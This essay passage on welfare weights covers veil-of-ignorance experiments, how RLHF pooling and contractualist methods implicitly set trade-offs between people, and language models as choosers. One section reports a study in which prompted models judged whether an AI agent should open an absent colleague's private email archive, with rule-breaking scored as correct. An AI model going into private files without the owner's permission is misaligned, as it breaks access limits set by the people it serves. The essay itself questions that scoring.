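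It may also be unclear whose norms to consult. Seabright describes an African woman from a traditional rural community who defies her mother by refusing to have her daughter circumcised. She might be mistaken about her society's rules, or she might see herself and her daughter as members of a wider society with different rules. A survey of prevailing norms would not settle this, because she and her mother disagree about which society to survey.

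Binmore denies that anyone can meet the demand for justification. He says that neither he nor anyone else has any source of moral authority. He regards his own hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing. But he thinks that if enough people in or near power share such hopes, they can change the social contract simply because they want to. He thinks reformers waste their time telling people how they ought to compare utilities, because people won't accept a reform as fair if it seems unfair by their own customs. His example is slavery in classical times, when he thinks nobody would have gained anything by urging abolition.

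This position is consistent, but it leaves existing norms without special authority. If no weights have a justification beyond what people happen to want, a society's use of r = 2 gives no one a reason to adopt that value, except to predict what people there will accept. Neither a reformer who wants Ben's utility to count for more nor a defender of the customary r = 2 can claim that morality requires their preferred weights.

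*Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, by Ślepowroński, asks how far Binmore's theory could guide policy if it were true. Binmore says that our sense of fairness did not evolve for the problems of a nation state, but he still proposes extending it to large-scale reforms. Ślepowroński thinks this step is weakly supported, and objects that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating people. He recommends using fairness norms alongside those other methods, without giving any of them priority. A town that followed this advice would need something other than its customary weights to decide when to use them.

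## What people choose when the veil is simulated

A town that doesn't want to rely on customary shares could ask its residents to choose without telling them which place each will occupy. Researchers have run experiments like this since the 1980s. Most hide only how much money a participant will receive, or whether she will be among the people a decision saves. Like Vickrey's immigrant, she keeps her own tastes, so she never has to imagine wanting a library when she wants a pool. An experiment can therefore show a lot about how people divide money and still not measure r.

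### Groups that choose an income rule

In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked small groups of students to discuss four rules for distributing income and agree on one. The rule would affect how much the students earned, but they didn't yet know which income class they would be in. They could choose to:

1. make the lowest income as high as possible, as maximin requires;
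2. make the average income as high as possible;
3. make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
4. make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that all 27 groups reached an agreement, 25 of them on the floor rule. Of the 149 participants, 109 favoured that rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report that three Polish researchers repeated the early experiments in Poland, where most groups also chose a floor. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, reran the design with language-model agents, which converged on the floor rule even more than people had.

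Rawls's prediction did badly here, but the result is weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it may seem. The three economic systems in the earlier example have yearly incomes, in thousands of dollars, of 30 and 45 (A), 28 and 90 (B), and 8 and 120 (C). A floor of 25 leads to B, as before. Adding up utilities with equal weights also leads to B if a person's utility is the logarithm of their income, since the sums are 7.21 for A, 7.83 for B and 6.87 for C. A group that chose B might be giving priority to the poor, or it might think that money does more for people who have little of it.

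The groups' choices therefore show which rule they preferred for dividing money, but not how they weighed one person's utility against another's. Even as a rule about money, a floor is incomplete until someone sets its level. A floor of 29 would lead to A, and a floor of 5 to C.

The popularity of the floor also varies between studies. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that in Müller and Renes's large and varied German sample, half the participants chose an equal allocation, 40% chose maximin and only 10% tried to maximize total income.

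### The same gamble with and without another person

Someone who chooses an equal division behind a veil may care about equality, or she may only be insuring herself against a bad draw. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated these motives by offering people the same gamble twice, once when it also affected another person and once when it affected only them.

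The participant had 12 units of money to divide between two roles. Half of whatever she moved from the first role to the second was lost, so splitting the money equally reduced the total.

| Units moved | First role receives | Second role receives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the veil, the participant chose how to divide money between two roles before a random draw gave her one of them. Another participant received the payment for the other role. In a second version, which she played alone, the draw was the same but nobody received the other payment. A third version had no veil, so the participant knew that she had the first role when she decided how much to give away.

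Hörisch (2007), the first version of the paper, reports that the experiment took place in Mannheim in 2005 with 167 students, who earned an average of about €16. All played the solitary gamble, 131 also chose behind the veil, and the other 36 chose knowing their role.

People moved more money to the second role behind the veil than when they knew they had the first role, but only a minority chose the equal split that maximin requires. In the 2008 version, Hörisch reports that men's choices didn't differ significantly between the veil and the solitary gamble, so for most of them the veil seems to have introduced only risk. Women chose more equal divisions when their choice affected another person.

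This weakens the common objection that only someone with an extreme fear of risk would choose maximin. A moderately cautious person might also choose the equal split if she cared enough about equality. Suppose she moves 4 units when alone and 6 when someone else is affected. The division changes from 8 and 2 to 6 and 3, so she gives up two units in the better role for one in the worse role because another person is there. We learn from this how much money she would sacrifice for a more equal division between herself and a stranger, but not how she compares their utilities, because she knows nothing about what the stranger would do with the money.

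Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) compared people behind a veil with people who judge from outside. They described to students an imaginary country with five regions, each with a different income, and asked which of two sets of incomes would be better for the country. Some students answered as outside observers, while others imagined having an equal chance of being assigned to each region.

The main test was of the transfer principle, which holds that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if the richer person stays at least as rich as the other. For example, it ranks incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 above 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. In an earlier survey of 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel, only 47% of answers to numerical questions agreed with the principle. In the 2009 study, outside observers followed it more often than people behind the veil did,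 except among students in Israel.

Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) found a similar difference when they asked students to evaluate two firms, each planning to hire 100 recent graduates into three types of job with different incomes. The answers of sympathetic observers differed significantly from those of people who imagined being one of the graduates. Only 10 to 13% of respondents obeyed the axioms of expected utility. Harsanyi's method relies on those axioms, so this is a serious problem for inferring weights from such choices.

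These studies used questionnaires, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. Traub and colleagues (2009) ran a related experiment in Hannover with 252 students, a random selection of whom received real payments. Participants ranked 12 distributions of income among five people. They treated transfers from richer to poorer people as improvements in 58% of the relevant comparisons behind the veil and in 62% when acting as a social planner, so the difference here was small.

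The ranking resembles what Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. Behind the veil, incomes of 0, 30, 40, 125 and 125 scored an average of 3.4 points out of a possible 11, despite having the highest mean, 64. The favourite, with 9.7 points, was 35, 35, 35, 45 and 90. Its mean is 48, but no distribution on the list has a higher minimum. Participants could have ranked it first by looking for a high floor, by applying maximin and breaking the tie with the mean, or by adding up utilities that rise steeply at low incomes.

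### Saving more people

Psychologists have also used the veil to test whether it changes the moral judgements people make afterwards. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used a classic dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save five others. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, which gave them a 5-in-6 chance of living if the one person was sacrificed and a 1-in-6 chance otherwise. They said what they would want the decision-maker to do, then judged the original dilemma, in which they knew they were not one of the six.

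People who had done this exercise were more likely to favour saving the larger number than people who hadn't. Huang and colleagues found the same effect for a medical dilemma, a policy for autonomous vehicles and a real donation. Further tests ruled out three simpler explanations: that people were merely repeating their first answer, that they had been led to think about probabilities, or that taking anyone's perspective would have had the same effect. However, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, discuss vehicle dilemmas in which people's choices depended on whether they had access to both parties' perspectives or only one.

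The donation comes closest to a trade-off between people's welfare. In an interview with Marketplace (2020), Huang said that $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. The veil group considered having a 2-in-3 chance of being an Indian who would benefit and a 1-in-3 chance of being an American who would. They were then more likely than the comparison group to give the money to the Indian charity.

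Someone who gives to that charity for this reason must value curing an American less than twice as much as curing an Indian, but we can't infer the exact weight from the choice. A donor who valued the American's sight at 1.5 times an Indian's would make the same choice as one who valued them equally. Offering different numbers of cures would narrow the range. In the dilemma with six people, the upper limit is 5 rather than 2, so we learn even less from the choice about how participants weigh one life against another.

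In a later paper, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, participants had something at stake. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked them whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients, who could expect to live longer if they survived. Older participants usually opposed favouring the young, but they supported it when they considered what they would want if they didn't know their age. The effect appeared in a study with 414 people and again in one with 1,276. The veil removed a bias, but participants were choosing a rule for allocating ventilators and did not say how many years of an older person's life would equal one year of a younger person's.

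### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, had participants decide whom an AI assistant should help. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, with an AI assistant that could harvest more. Participants believed the other three members were people, but they were computer programs.

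The four members had fields of different densities, so some could expect much larger harvests than others. The participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to "collect as many trees as possible" or to collect trees for whoever was most disadvantaged at the start. An assistant following the first principle would work mainly in the denser fields, which belonged to people already doing well (Google DeepMind, 2023). Participants behind the veil chose before learning which field they had, while those in the comparison group already knew.

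Participants expected a bonus for each tree in their own field, including any the assistant collected there. In the first study the total bonus could reach £1.50, and the researchers eventually paid everyone the full amount so that nobody lost money by being generous.

The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. A ratio of 2.6 means that if half of an informed group chose to help the worst off, about 72% of a similar group behind the veil would do so.

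| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | |

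The two large studies give the most precise estimates and suggest a much smaller effect than the first study did. The effect also depended on wording. In study 5, which showed participants bar charts of who would get what but left out the verbal descriptions, the veil made no significant difference. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason morally about the choice. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have prompted participants to think they ought to help.

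After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new position at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The informative answers came from participants whose original choice would now cost them money. In study 2, these participants kept their original choice in the following proportions.

| Original choice | Chose behind the veil | Knew their position |
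|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

People were therefore more likely to stick with a choice made behind the veil, but only if that choice helped the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues found that participants stuck with choices made behind the veil more often overall in studies 1 to 3, but found no significant difference in studies 4 and 5. No bonus depended on the second answer, so participants could appear consistent without losing money.

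The researchers also examined what predicted people's choices behind the veil. They measured attitudes to risk and political views with a questionnaire, and asked participants to explain their choice in their own words. In study 1, the best predictor was whether participants mentioned fairness or equality in their explanation. It scored 51.2% on a statistical measure of fit, compared with 6.5% for risk attitudes, 2.5% for a liberal-conservative scale and 1.0% for a left-right scale. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

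The comparison is somewhat biased towards fairness. People explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst off is likely to call that choice fair whatever her motive was, whereas the risk question had nothing to do with the choice of principle. Study 4 also casts doubt on the fairness explanation, because participants who knew they were playing with bots had nobody to treat unfairly, yet the veil still made them more likely to protect the worst position, which might turn out to be their own. Schildberg-Hörisch's solitary gamble would better show how much of the effect was insurance.

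None of the five studies measured a welfare weight. If the assistant could collect 20 trees in the best field or 10 in the worst, someone who chose the 10 would be counting each of them at least twice as much as a tree in the best field, but the true figure might be three times or fifty. By varying the numbers until people switched, the researchers could have estimated a rate of exchange between trees in different fields. To convert this into a rate between people's utilities, they would also have needed to know what the bonus meant to each person.

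In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), two of the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the United Kingdom. In their paper, Weidinger and colleagues recommend offering more principles in future, including a guaranteed minimum combined with maximization, which was the favourite of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups but was not an option in this study.

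### Why the greater good won in one case and the worst off in the other

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take their findings as support for consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. Weidinger and colleagues' findings seem to give more support to Rawls. But the participants faced such different choices that people with the same values could have produced both sets of findings.

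In the dilemma with six people, somebody dies under either option, so the worst outcome is equally bad. A rule that then compares the next-worst-off person, as in Harsanyi's example of the two patients, favours saving the five, and so does utilitarianism. The two views also agree about the donation, which leaves someone blind in any case. Even the ventilator policy doesn't clearly separate them, because a patient who dies young has had less life than one who dies old and might count as worse off. Huang and colleagues' participants could therefore favour the greater good without giving up much concern for the worst off, whereas Weidinger and colleagues made their participants choose between the two.

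The two choices also differ in whether they serve self-interest. Someone who might be any of the six people has the best chance of survival if the decision-maker saves five. Someone who might have any of the four fields lowers her expected bonus if she chooses to have the assistant help the worst off instead of collecting as many trees as possible. She can afford to do that when at most £1.50 is at stake. She might be less willing if the assistant were allocating a year's income, though she might also be more afraid of ending up with the worst field.

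The comparison groups also differed. In the dilemma with six people, the comparison group had no personal stake, and many people hesitate to sacrifice one person to save five. In the harvesting task, the comparison group knew their positions and could earn more by choosing the principle that favoured them. The veil weakened a moral reluctance in the first experiment and removed a selfish motive in the second, so it isn't surprising that it changed people's choices differently.

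### Putting a number on the trade-off

Some surveys do estimate weights, but without a veil. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) asked a representative sample of Finns about income. They assumed that an extra euro for someone with income y has a social value of y to the power of −e. If e is 0, a euro counts equally for everyone. The higher e is, the more a euro for the poor counts relative to a euro for the rich.

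They asked about e in two ways. One question proposed taxing people with more than €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800, with much of the money lost in the transfer. A majority rejected the tax even in a version that anyone with e above 0.5 should have accepted. The other question offered two wage distributions, one more equal and one with a higher average. Most people chose the more equal one even in the version designed for an e of 3.

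We can turn these answers into weights by comparing someone at €800 with someone at €3,300. The poorer person's euro counts about twice as much if e is 0.5, and about 70 times as much if e is 3. The typical respondent's answer thus implied a weight below 2 on one question and above 70 on the other. Schokkaert and Tarroux report similar gaps in other studies. They suggest that people may favour whatever the question presents as the existing situation, or may think differently about taxes than about wages.

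Even a consistent answer would combine how much a euro benefits a poor person with how much priority that person deserves, so it would not be a pure welfare weight. Surveys about health don't involve money, but their results also vary widely. Using a similar formula for differences in health between rich and poor, Dolan and Tsuchiya estimated an exponent of 29, while a study that gave respondents more information found about 10. If the poor can expect 60 healthy years and the rich 70, a small health gain for a poor person counts about 87 times as much as the same gain for a rich person on the higher estimate, and nearly 5 times as much on the lower one.

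Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán (2005) surveyed 300 residents of the Barcelona area to compare health trade-offs made behind a veil and in front of it. In front of the veil, respondents acted as decision-makers and weighed the number of people treated against the severity of their illness. For instance, a respondent might value preventing one death as much as curing 50 people of a painful condition. If she judged the same way behind the veil, she would accept up to a 2% risk of death to be cured herself. But the two methods produced very different values for the same health states, and respondents acting as decision-makers thought it more important to prevent deaths.

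Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that people's choices behind a veil don't match their judgements as outside observers, although Harsanyi treats the two as equivalent in his equal-chance assumption. Harsanyi could reply that he was describing how moral judgements ought to work, but a town that surveyed its residents behind a veil still couldn't assume they would give the same answers if asked what was right.

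To measure r itself, an experimenter would have to describe Ana and Ben to the participants, including how much each uses pools and libraries. She could then use Hammond's method and ask how many percentage points added to Ben's chance of the library would be as good as 30 points added to Ana's chance of the pool. Asking a second group to compare the two gains directly, as outsiders, would show whether imagining the lottery changes the answer.

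## Applying the procedure to an AI system

An AI assistant that serves both Ana and Ben has to favour one of them whenever they want incompatible things, even if nobody has measured r. Suppose it recommends plan R whenever the town asks it about P, Q and R. If it is adding up utilities, it is acting as if r were above 1.5, although its developers may never have thought about how Ben's gains compare with Ana's.

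Such weights come partly from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. The developer pools these ratings and trains the model to give the kinds of response raters preferred. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how this affects people who disagree.

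### Weights from pooled ratings

Suppose the town has built the small pool and the small library but can heat only one at a time. An AI system decides which to heat each morning and each evening, and Ana and Ben rate its decisions. When they compare the two buildings, Ana picks the pool 95% of the time for mornings and 73% for evenings. Ben picks the library 73% of the time for mornings and 95% for evenings.

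Wojtowicz and colleagues use a standard model of such choices, in which people choose more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the preferred option. Ana's odds of picking the pool for the morning are about 20 to 1, so heating the pool is worth 3 more to her than heating the library. In the evening her odds are 2.7 to 1, so the difference is 1. Ben prefers the library, by 1 in the morning and 3 in the evening.

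They then describe a system by its "impact". For each kind of request, they take how often the system heats the pool, subtract one half, and multiply by that kind's share of all requests. A system that always heats the pool in the morning and never in the evening has an impact of 0.25 for mornings and −0.25 for evenings. Ana's welfare is 3 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.5 higher than it would be under a system that decides at random, and Ben's is also 0.5 higher.

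Working with impacts makes it much easier to find the best system. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, here a square, and any weighted sum of welfare is largest at one of its corners. Every impact inside the shape corresponds to a setting of the model's parameters, so a designer can decide how the system should affect people and then find parameters that produce that effect.

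In their main result about RLHF, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as the much simpler procedure of picking a rater at random for each request and doing what that person would choose. This holds if the requests in training resemble the ones the system later receives. The table shows what this result means for Ana and Ben.

| How the system decides | Mornings with a heated pool | Evenings with a heated pool | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
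|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, equal weights | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled ratings, half from people like Ana | 61% | 39% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pooled ratings, three quarters from people like Ana | 78% | 56% | 0.45 | −0.23 |

If the company that collects the ratings happens to recruit more swimmers, Ben ends up worse off than if the system had decided at random, even if nobody judges that swimmers matter more. Pooling also loses most of the benefit of a compromise that heats the pool when Ana cares most and the library when Ben does. If both neighbours always picked their favourite building, the ratings would contain no information about how much they cared. A system trained on equal numbers of ratings from each would then heat each building half the time, leaving both with a welfare of 0.

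Using the strength of people's preferences has its own drawback, because people can exaggerate. If Ana claims to prefer the pool every time, pooled training with equal numbers of ratings raises her welfare from 0.11 to 0.21 and lowers Ben's to −0.10. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always benefits the person who does it when the ratings reflect strength in this way. It no longer does when the system counts only which side each person is on, but then the system can't find the compromise.

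Researchers used people's choices in four areas to measure how much utility is lost by ignoring the strength of preferences. For each request, they compared following a randomly chosen participant's choice with picking the option that had the largest total utility. The average majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides.

| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
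|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which response a language model should give | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which charity should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where more people agreed. In theory it can be almost total, because a small group can care enormously about something that the majority opposes only slightly. None of the four data sets showed this pattern.

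A designer can protect people by setting a minimum for each person's welfare. Suppose someone has given Ana a weight of 0.8 and Ben a weight of 0.2. The largest weighted sum comes from heating the pool all the time, which gives Ana 1 and Ben −1. If the designer requires that nobody do worse than under random decisions, the system still heats the pool every morning but only on one evening in three, which gives Ana 0.67 and Ben 0.

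Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor always amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here Ben's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.27, so his utility counts a third as much as Ana's instead of a quarter. The designer didn't choose this ratio, which follows from the floor and from what the two neighbours want. In the data on language-model responses, from 2,387 people, some participants did worse than under random decisions both when the system maximized the sum and under pooled training. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because meeting the floors of a small number of participants required large welfare losses for others.

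### What the ratings measure

These calculations require a value of r. Ana's and Ben's utilities don't reliably supply one, even though they come from the same formula, because the formula measures how consistently people choose, and people can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to how much they care.

Suppose Ben wants the library as much as before but rates the system's decisions in a hurry after work. He picks the library only 68% of the time for evenings and 56% for mornings, so his estimated differences shrink to a quarter of their former size, 0.75 and 0.25. In the evening, Ana's 1 now outweighs Ben's 0.75, so a system that maximizes the sum with equal weights heats the pool both morning and evening. Ben's haste has the same effect as cutting r from 1 to 0.25.

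People who always answer the same comparison the same way raise the opposite problem. Their odds of choosing one option over the other are infinite, so any finite estimate of their utilities depends on how many questions they answered and on a statistical penalty that keeps the estimates from growing too large. The participants in the kidney study were fairly close to this, changing their answer only 6.9% of the time when they saw the same comparison twice.

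Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to justify weighted sums of utilities. The theorem requires vNM utilities, which represent people's preferences over lotteries, and log-odds represent those preferences only under a further assumption. If Ana's numbers are vNM utilities, she should be indifferent between heating the pool on one morning in three and heating it every evening, with the library heated the rest of the time. A researcher could ask her whether she is. If she isn't, the theorem doesn't support adding her numbers to Ben's.

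A rater comparing two responses can also prefer one for reasons she wouldn't endorse. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preferences mix people's values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, without any information that separates them. Researchers have proposed excluding distorted choices, but somebody then has to decide which choices count as distorted, on grounds other than the preferences themselves.

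The raters are often not the people affected. In the kidney study, a participant's "welfare" means how closely the system follows that participant's views on who should get a kidney. The participants give weights to patients and the designer gives weights to participants, so equal weights for participants do not imply equal weights for patients. If most participants prefer to treat younger patients, a system that gives every participant the same say will usually put older patients last. The participants are like observers A and B, who had to combine their views about Ana and Ben, except that nobody has asked the participants to be impartial.

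A developer could use hypothetical choice to replace these accidental weights with deliberate ones. The developer could have people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance and build a system that follows those principles, have the system work out what people would agree to in each case, or have language models act as the choosers.

### Principles that people choose for the system

Weidinger and colleagues took the first approach when they asked people to choose a principle for an assistant that harvested trees. Their participants did not have to supply r because the researchers had already decided to count trees. An assistant that collects as many trees as possible counts a tree in one person's field the same as a tree in anyone else's, however much the bonus matters to each person.

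This works less well for an assistant that deals with both swimming and reading. Behind a veil, residents could vote for "do the most good overall", but the assistant couldn't apply that principle to the pool and the library without comparing Ana's gains with Ben's. If the residents don't provide the rate of exchange r, the developer has to choose one when turning the principle into a formula, or the trained model will use one that nobody chose. "Help whoever is worst off" doesn't need r, but it requires a comparison of levels, so someone still has to define what makes one resident worse off than another. Residents could supply r themselves by answering Hammond's question about how many percentage points of Ben's chances are worth 30 of Ana's, but the town would then have to combine their different answers.

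Developers also write principles themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, the developer gives the model a written list of principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of the list, and the developer trains it on the revised versions. The developer then uses ratings based on the same list to train a second model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Edelman and colleagues say that both this method and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how that company's models should behave, express values as text and leave the interpretation to the language model.

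They object that such a text doesn't specify what a value is or how one value supports another, so it gives the model little help in applying vague principles to new situations. They warn that developers end up patching the text each time a principle fails. They prefer an alternative that gives values a more definite structure, though they say it is still mostly theoretical.

A developer could try to set welfare weights by adding a sentence to such a document that tells the assistant to act as if it might turn out to be any of the people affected. This instruction would give the assistant equal odds of being Ana or Ben, but it wouldn't specify how large their gains are. The model would have to estimate r from what it had learned about swimmers and readers, so two models trained on different data could choose different plans under the same instruction.

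### Approximating what people would agree to

Levine and colleagues propose resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system should look for an agreement that the affected people would accept. Contractualist theories base moral rules on agreement. The ideal is the agreement that rational people would reach with full information and unlimited time. Neither people nor AI systems can usually work that out, so the system should use shortcuts and choose among them according to how much effort the situation deserves.

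To make the ideal precise, they suggest the Nash bargaining solution that Binmore used, which maximizes the product of people's gains. Suppose that if Ana and Ben don't agree, each will be as badly off as under their least favourite plan. The product is then 0 for P and R, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for Q, so Q wins. As in Binmore's examples, the result doesn't depend on r.

However, the Nash solution depends on what happens without an agreement. If the town will build the library by default, Ben would lose by accepting either P or Q. No alternative benefits both neighbours, so the library goes ahead. An assistant that uses the Nash solution doesn't have to compare the neighbours' gains, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever set the default.

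Levine and colleagues arrange the shortcuts by how the system reaches an agreement and by what the agreement is about.

| | One particular case | Weights on people's welfare | Rules for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People negotiate | The people affected settle their dispute | A public health body decides how to trade off patients' interests | A legislature passes a law |
| The system simulates a negotiation | It predicts what these people would agree to | It predicts how much weight people will think a decision gives them | It asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule |
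| The system reuses earlier results | It follows a similar case | It applies stored weights | It applies a stored rule |

Negotiating over a particular case is the most accurate method but takes the most effort, while applying a stored rule takes the least. Stored weights are suitable when negotiating would take too much effort and a weighted sum of utilities approximates the result well. Levine and colleagues suggest weighting everyone's welfare equally by default and adjusting the weights to suit the system's purpose. As with Harsanyi's theorem, "equally" has a definite meaning only after someone has put Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale.

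For each method, the system estimates the product of the gains people would get and subtracts a penalty for using the method, which includes computing time and the trouble of asking people what they want. It then picks the method with the highest result. Subtracting a penalty makes the choice depend again on the units used for each person's utility. Suppose a stored rule gives each neighbour a gain of 0.5 with no penalty, while simulating a negotiation would lead to Q with a penalty of 0.15. The rule scores 0.25 and the simulation scores 0.36 − 0.15 = 0.21, so the system uses the rule. If we double all of Ben's utilities, which changes nothing about what he wants, the scores become 0.5 and 0.57, and the system runs the simulation. The formula therefore works only if someone has decided how much computing time a unit of each person's utility is worth. Levine and colleagues present the formula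 as one possible formalization.

The researchers also tested whether DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could follow the approach when prompted to. They developed the prompts on 130 stories about a man who is offered money to interfere with his neighbour's property, then used 240 stories about AI agents deciding whether to break a rule. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule would do serious harm for little benefit. In the 120 hard ones, it would do little harm and benefit everyone involved, so the researchers counted breaking the rule as correct.

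In one hard story, a project can go ahead only if the agent opens a work email in the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who is away and can't be reached. If the project succeeds, Chloe and her team will share a bonus and keep their jobs for two years. Each model received four versions of the instructions:

- Give a yes-or-no answer with no particular method.
- Find the most obvious rules that apply and follow them.
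- Simulate a negotiation among everyone affected, aiming for the greatest mutual benefit.
- Choose between following rules and simulating a negotiation. Negotiate only if the situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate.

DeepSeek R1's answer was that the agent should leave Chloe's archive alone under the first two instructions and open it under the other two. Across all the stories, simulated negotiation was almost always correct by the researchers' standard but produced the most text. Rule-following produced less text but did badly on the hard stories. Letting the model choose its method fell between the two on both counts, and it helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

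The researchers defined the correct answer as the one that benefits everyone, and the instructions for simulated negotiation told the model to look for exactly that and to ignore other ideas about morality, including rights. This makes the method's near-perfect score less impressive. The experiment shows that these models could follow the method and that a short prompt could get them to use it sparingly, but not that the answers were right. Someone who thinks an agent should stay out of private files until the owner gives permission would choose the opposite answer in many of the hard stories.

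The stories also don't involve the problem that welfare weights are meant to solve. In the hard ones everyone gains, including the person the rule protects. The agent never has to choose between P and R, where one neighbour gains everything and the other gets nothing. Levine and colleagues mention a choice behind a veil of ignorance as another method a system might use, but they didn't test it. If a system used it, the simulated chooser would need a value of r, which the model would have to supply.

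### Language models as the choosers

A language model has no house, job or hobby of its own to protect, which might make it a good impartial observer. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes language models as an inversion of Rawls's veil, because Rawls asked people to forget their identities, while a model contains representations of many identities without living as any of them. The essay also asks whether such a model just averages the opinions in its training data or repeats the outlook of the institutions that produced most of the text. If so, its value of r would roughly summarize what people have written, weighted by how much they wrote.

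When Deck and colleagues reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents, the agents favoured an income floor even more uniformly than people had. Each agent had a written persona, and the agents' judgements depended significantly on which language model ran them and on the language of the persona descriptions.

Describing the same resident in Spanish instead of English doesn't change what that resident wants, so if the model chooses a different principle, impartiality can't explain the change. One possible reason is that the language of the prompt affects how the model treats risk. Deck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Leng in which language models showed more human-like aversion to losses when prompted in Spanish or French than in English or Chinese. A chooser who fears losses more will usually insist on a higher minimum behind the veil.

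The stronger agreement among AI agents also deserves some suspicion. When 25 groups of people independently choose the same rule, their agreement shows that it appeals to people with different histories, but 25 groups of agents running on the same model share one training history, so their agreement may only show that the model tends to produce similar answers. If a town simulated all 1,000 residents as observers and obtained 1,000 similar values of r, it would be wrong to treat them as 1,000 opinions, because a persona in a prompt isn't equivalent to a person. Deck and colleagues make a related point about research that treats agreement with human majorities as proof of good moral judgement, since a rule's popularity doesn't show that it is right.

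Models also have habits when they divide things without a veil, and these might carry over to choices made behind one. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on decisions about allocating medical resources in which principles of medical ethics conflicted. All of them chose justice more often than any other principle, from 57% of the time for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. They mostly took justice to mean equal shares, and less often to mean giving more to people with greater needs.

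*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly chose to "decide randomly" when that was one of three options in a healthcare decision. To see whether the wording mattered, it also tested "flip a coin", "leave it to chance" and "decline to choose" on five models, running each condition ten times. The models picked the option about equally often under all the wordings that described an equal chance. They picked it less often when it was worded as "decline to choose", but still in most trials.

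Their preference for randomizing was therefore fairly robust, unlike the results with personas in different languages. It could still lead to a poor decision for Ana and Ben, who both prefer Q to a coin toss between the pool and the library. A model that chose the coin toss because it looks fair would leave both neighbours worse off than one that looked for a compromise.

### What the assistant has to be told

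Suppose the town asks an assistant to recommend P, Q or R and adds, "Choose as if you might be either Ana or Ben." Vickrey's immigrant would consult her own tastes, but the assistant doesn't swim or borrow books, so it has to take on theirs. It then needs the following information:

1. Who counts. The town may mean only Ana and Ben, or all 1,000 residents.
2. The odds of being each of them.
3. The options, including whether it may toss a coin, and what happens if it recommends nothing.
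4. What each person wants, measured by the lotteries they would accept.
5. The scale ratio r.
6. How to treat risk: whether to add utilities, or to give extra weight to whoever does worse.
7. Which of Ana's and Ben's situations are equally good, if the answer to the previous question depends on who is worse off.

The instruction to choose as if it might be either neighbour settles who counts and suggests equal odds of being each. Ana and Ben can tell the assistant what they want. The table shows that the remaining items can change the recommendation. It assumes that Ana's worst plan would leave her as badly off as Ben's worst plan would leave him.

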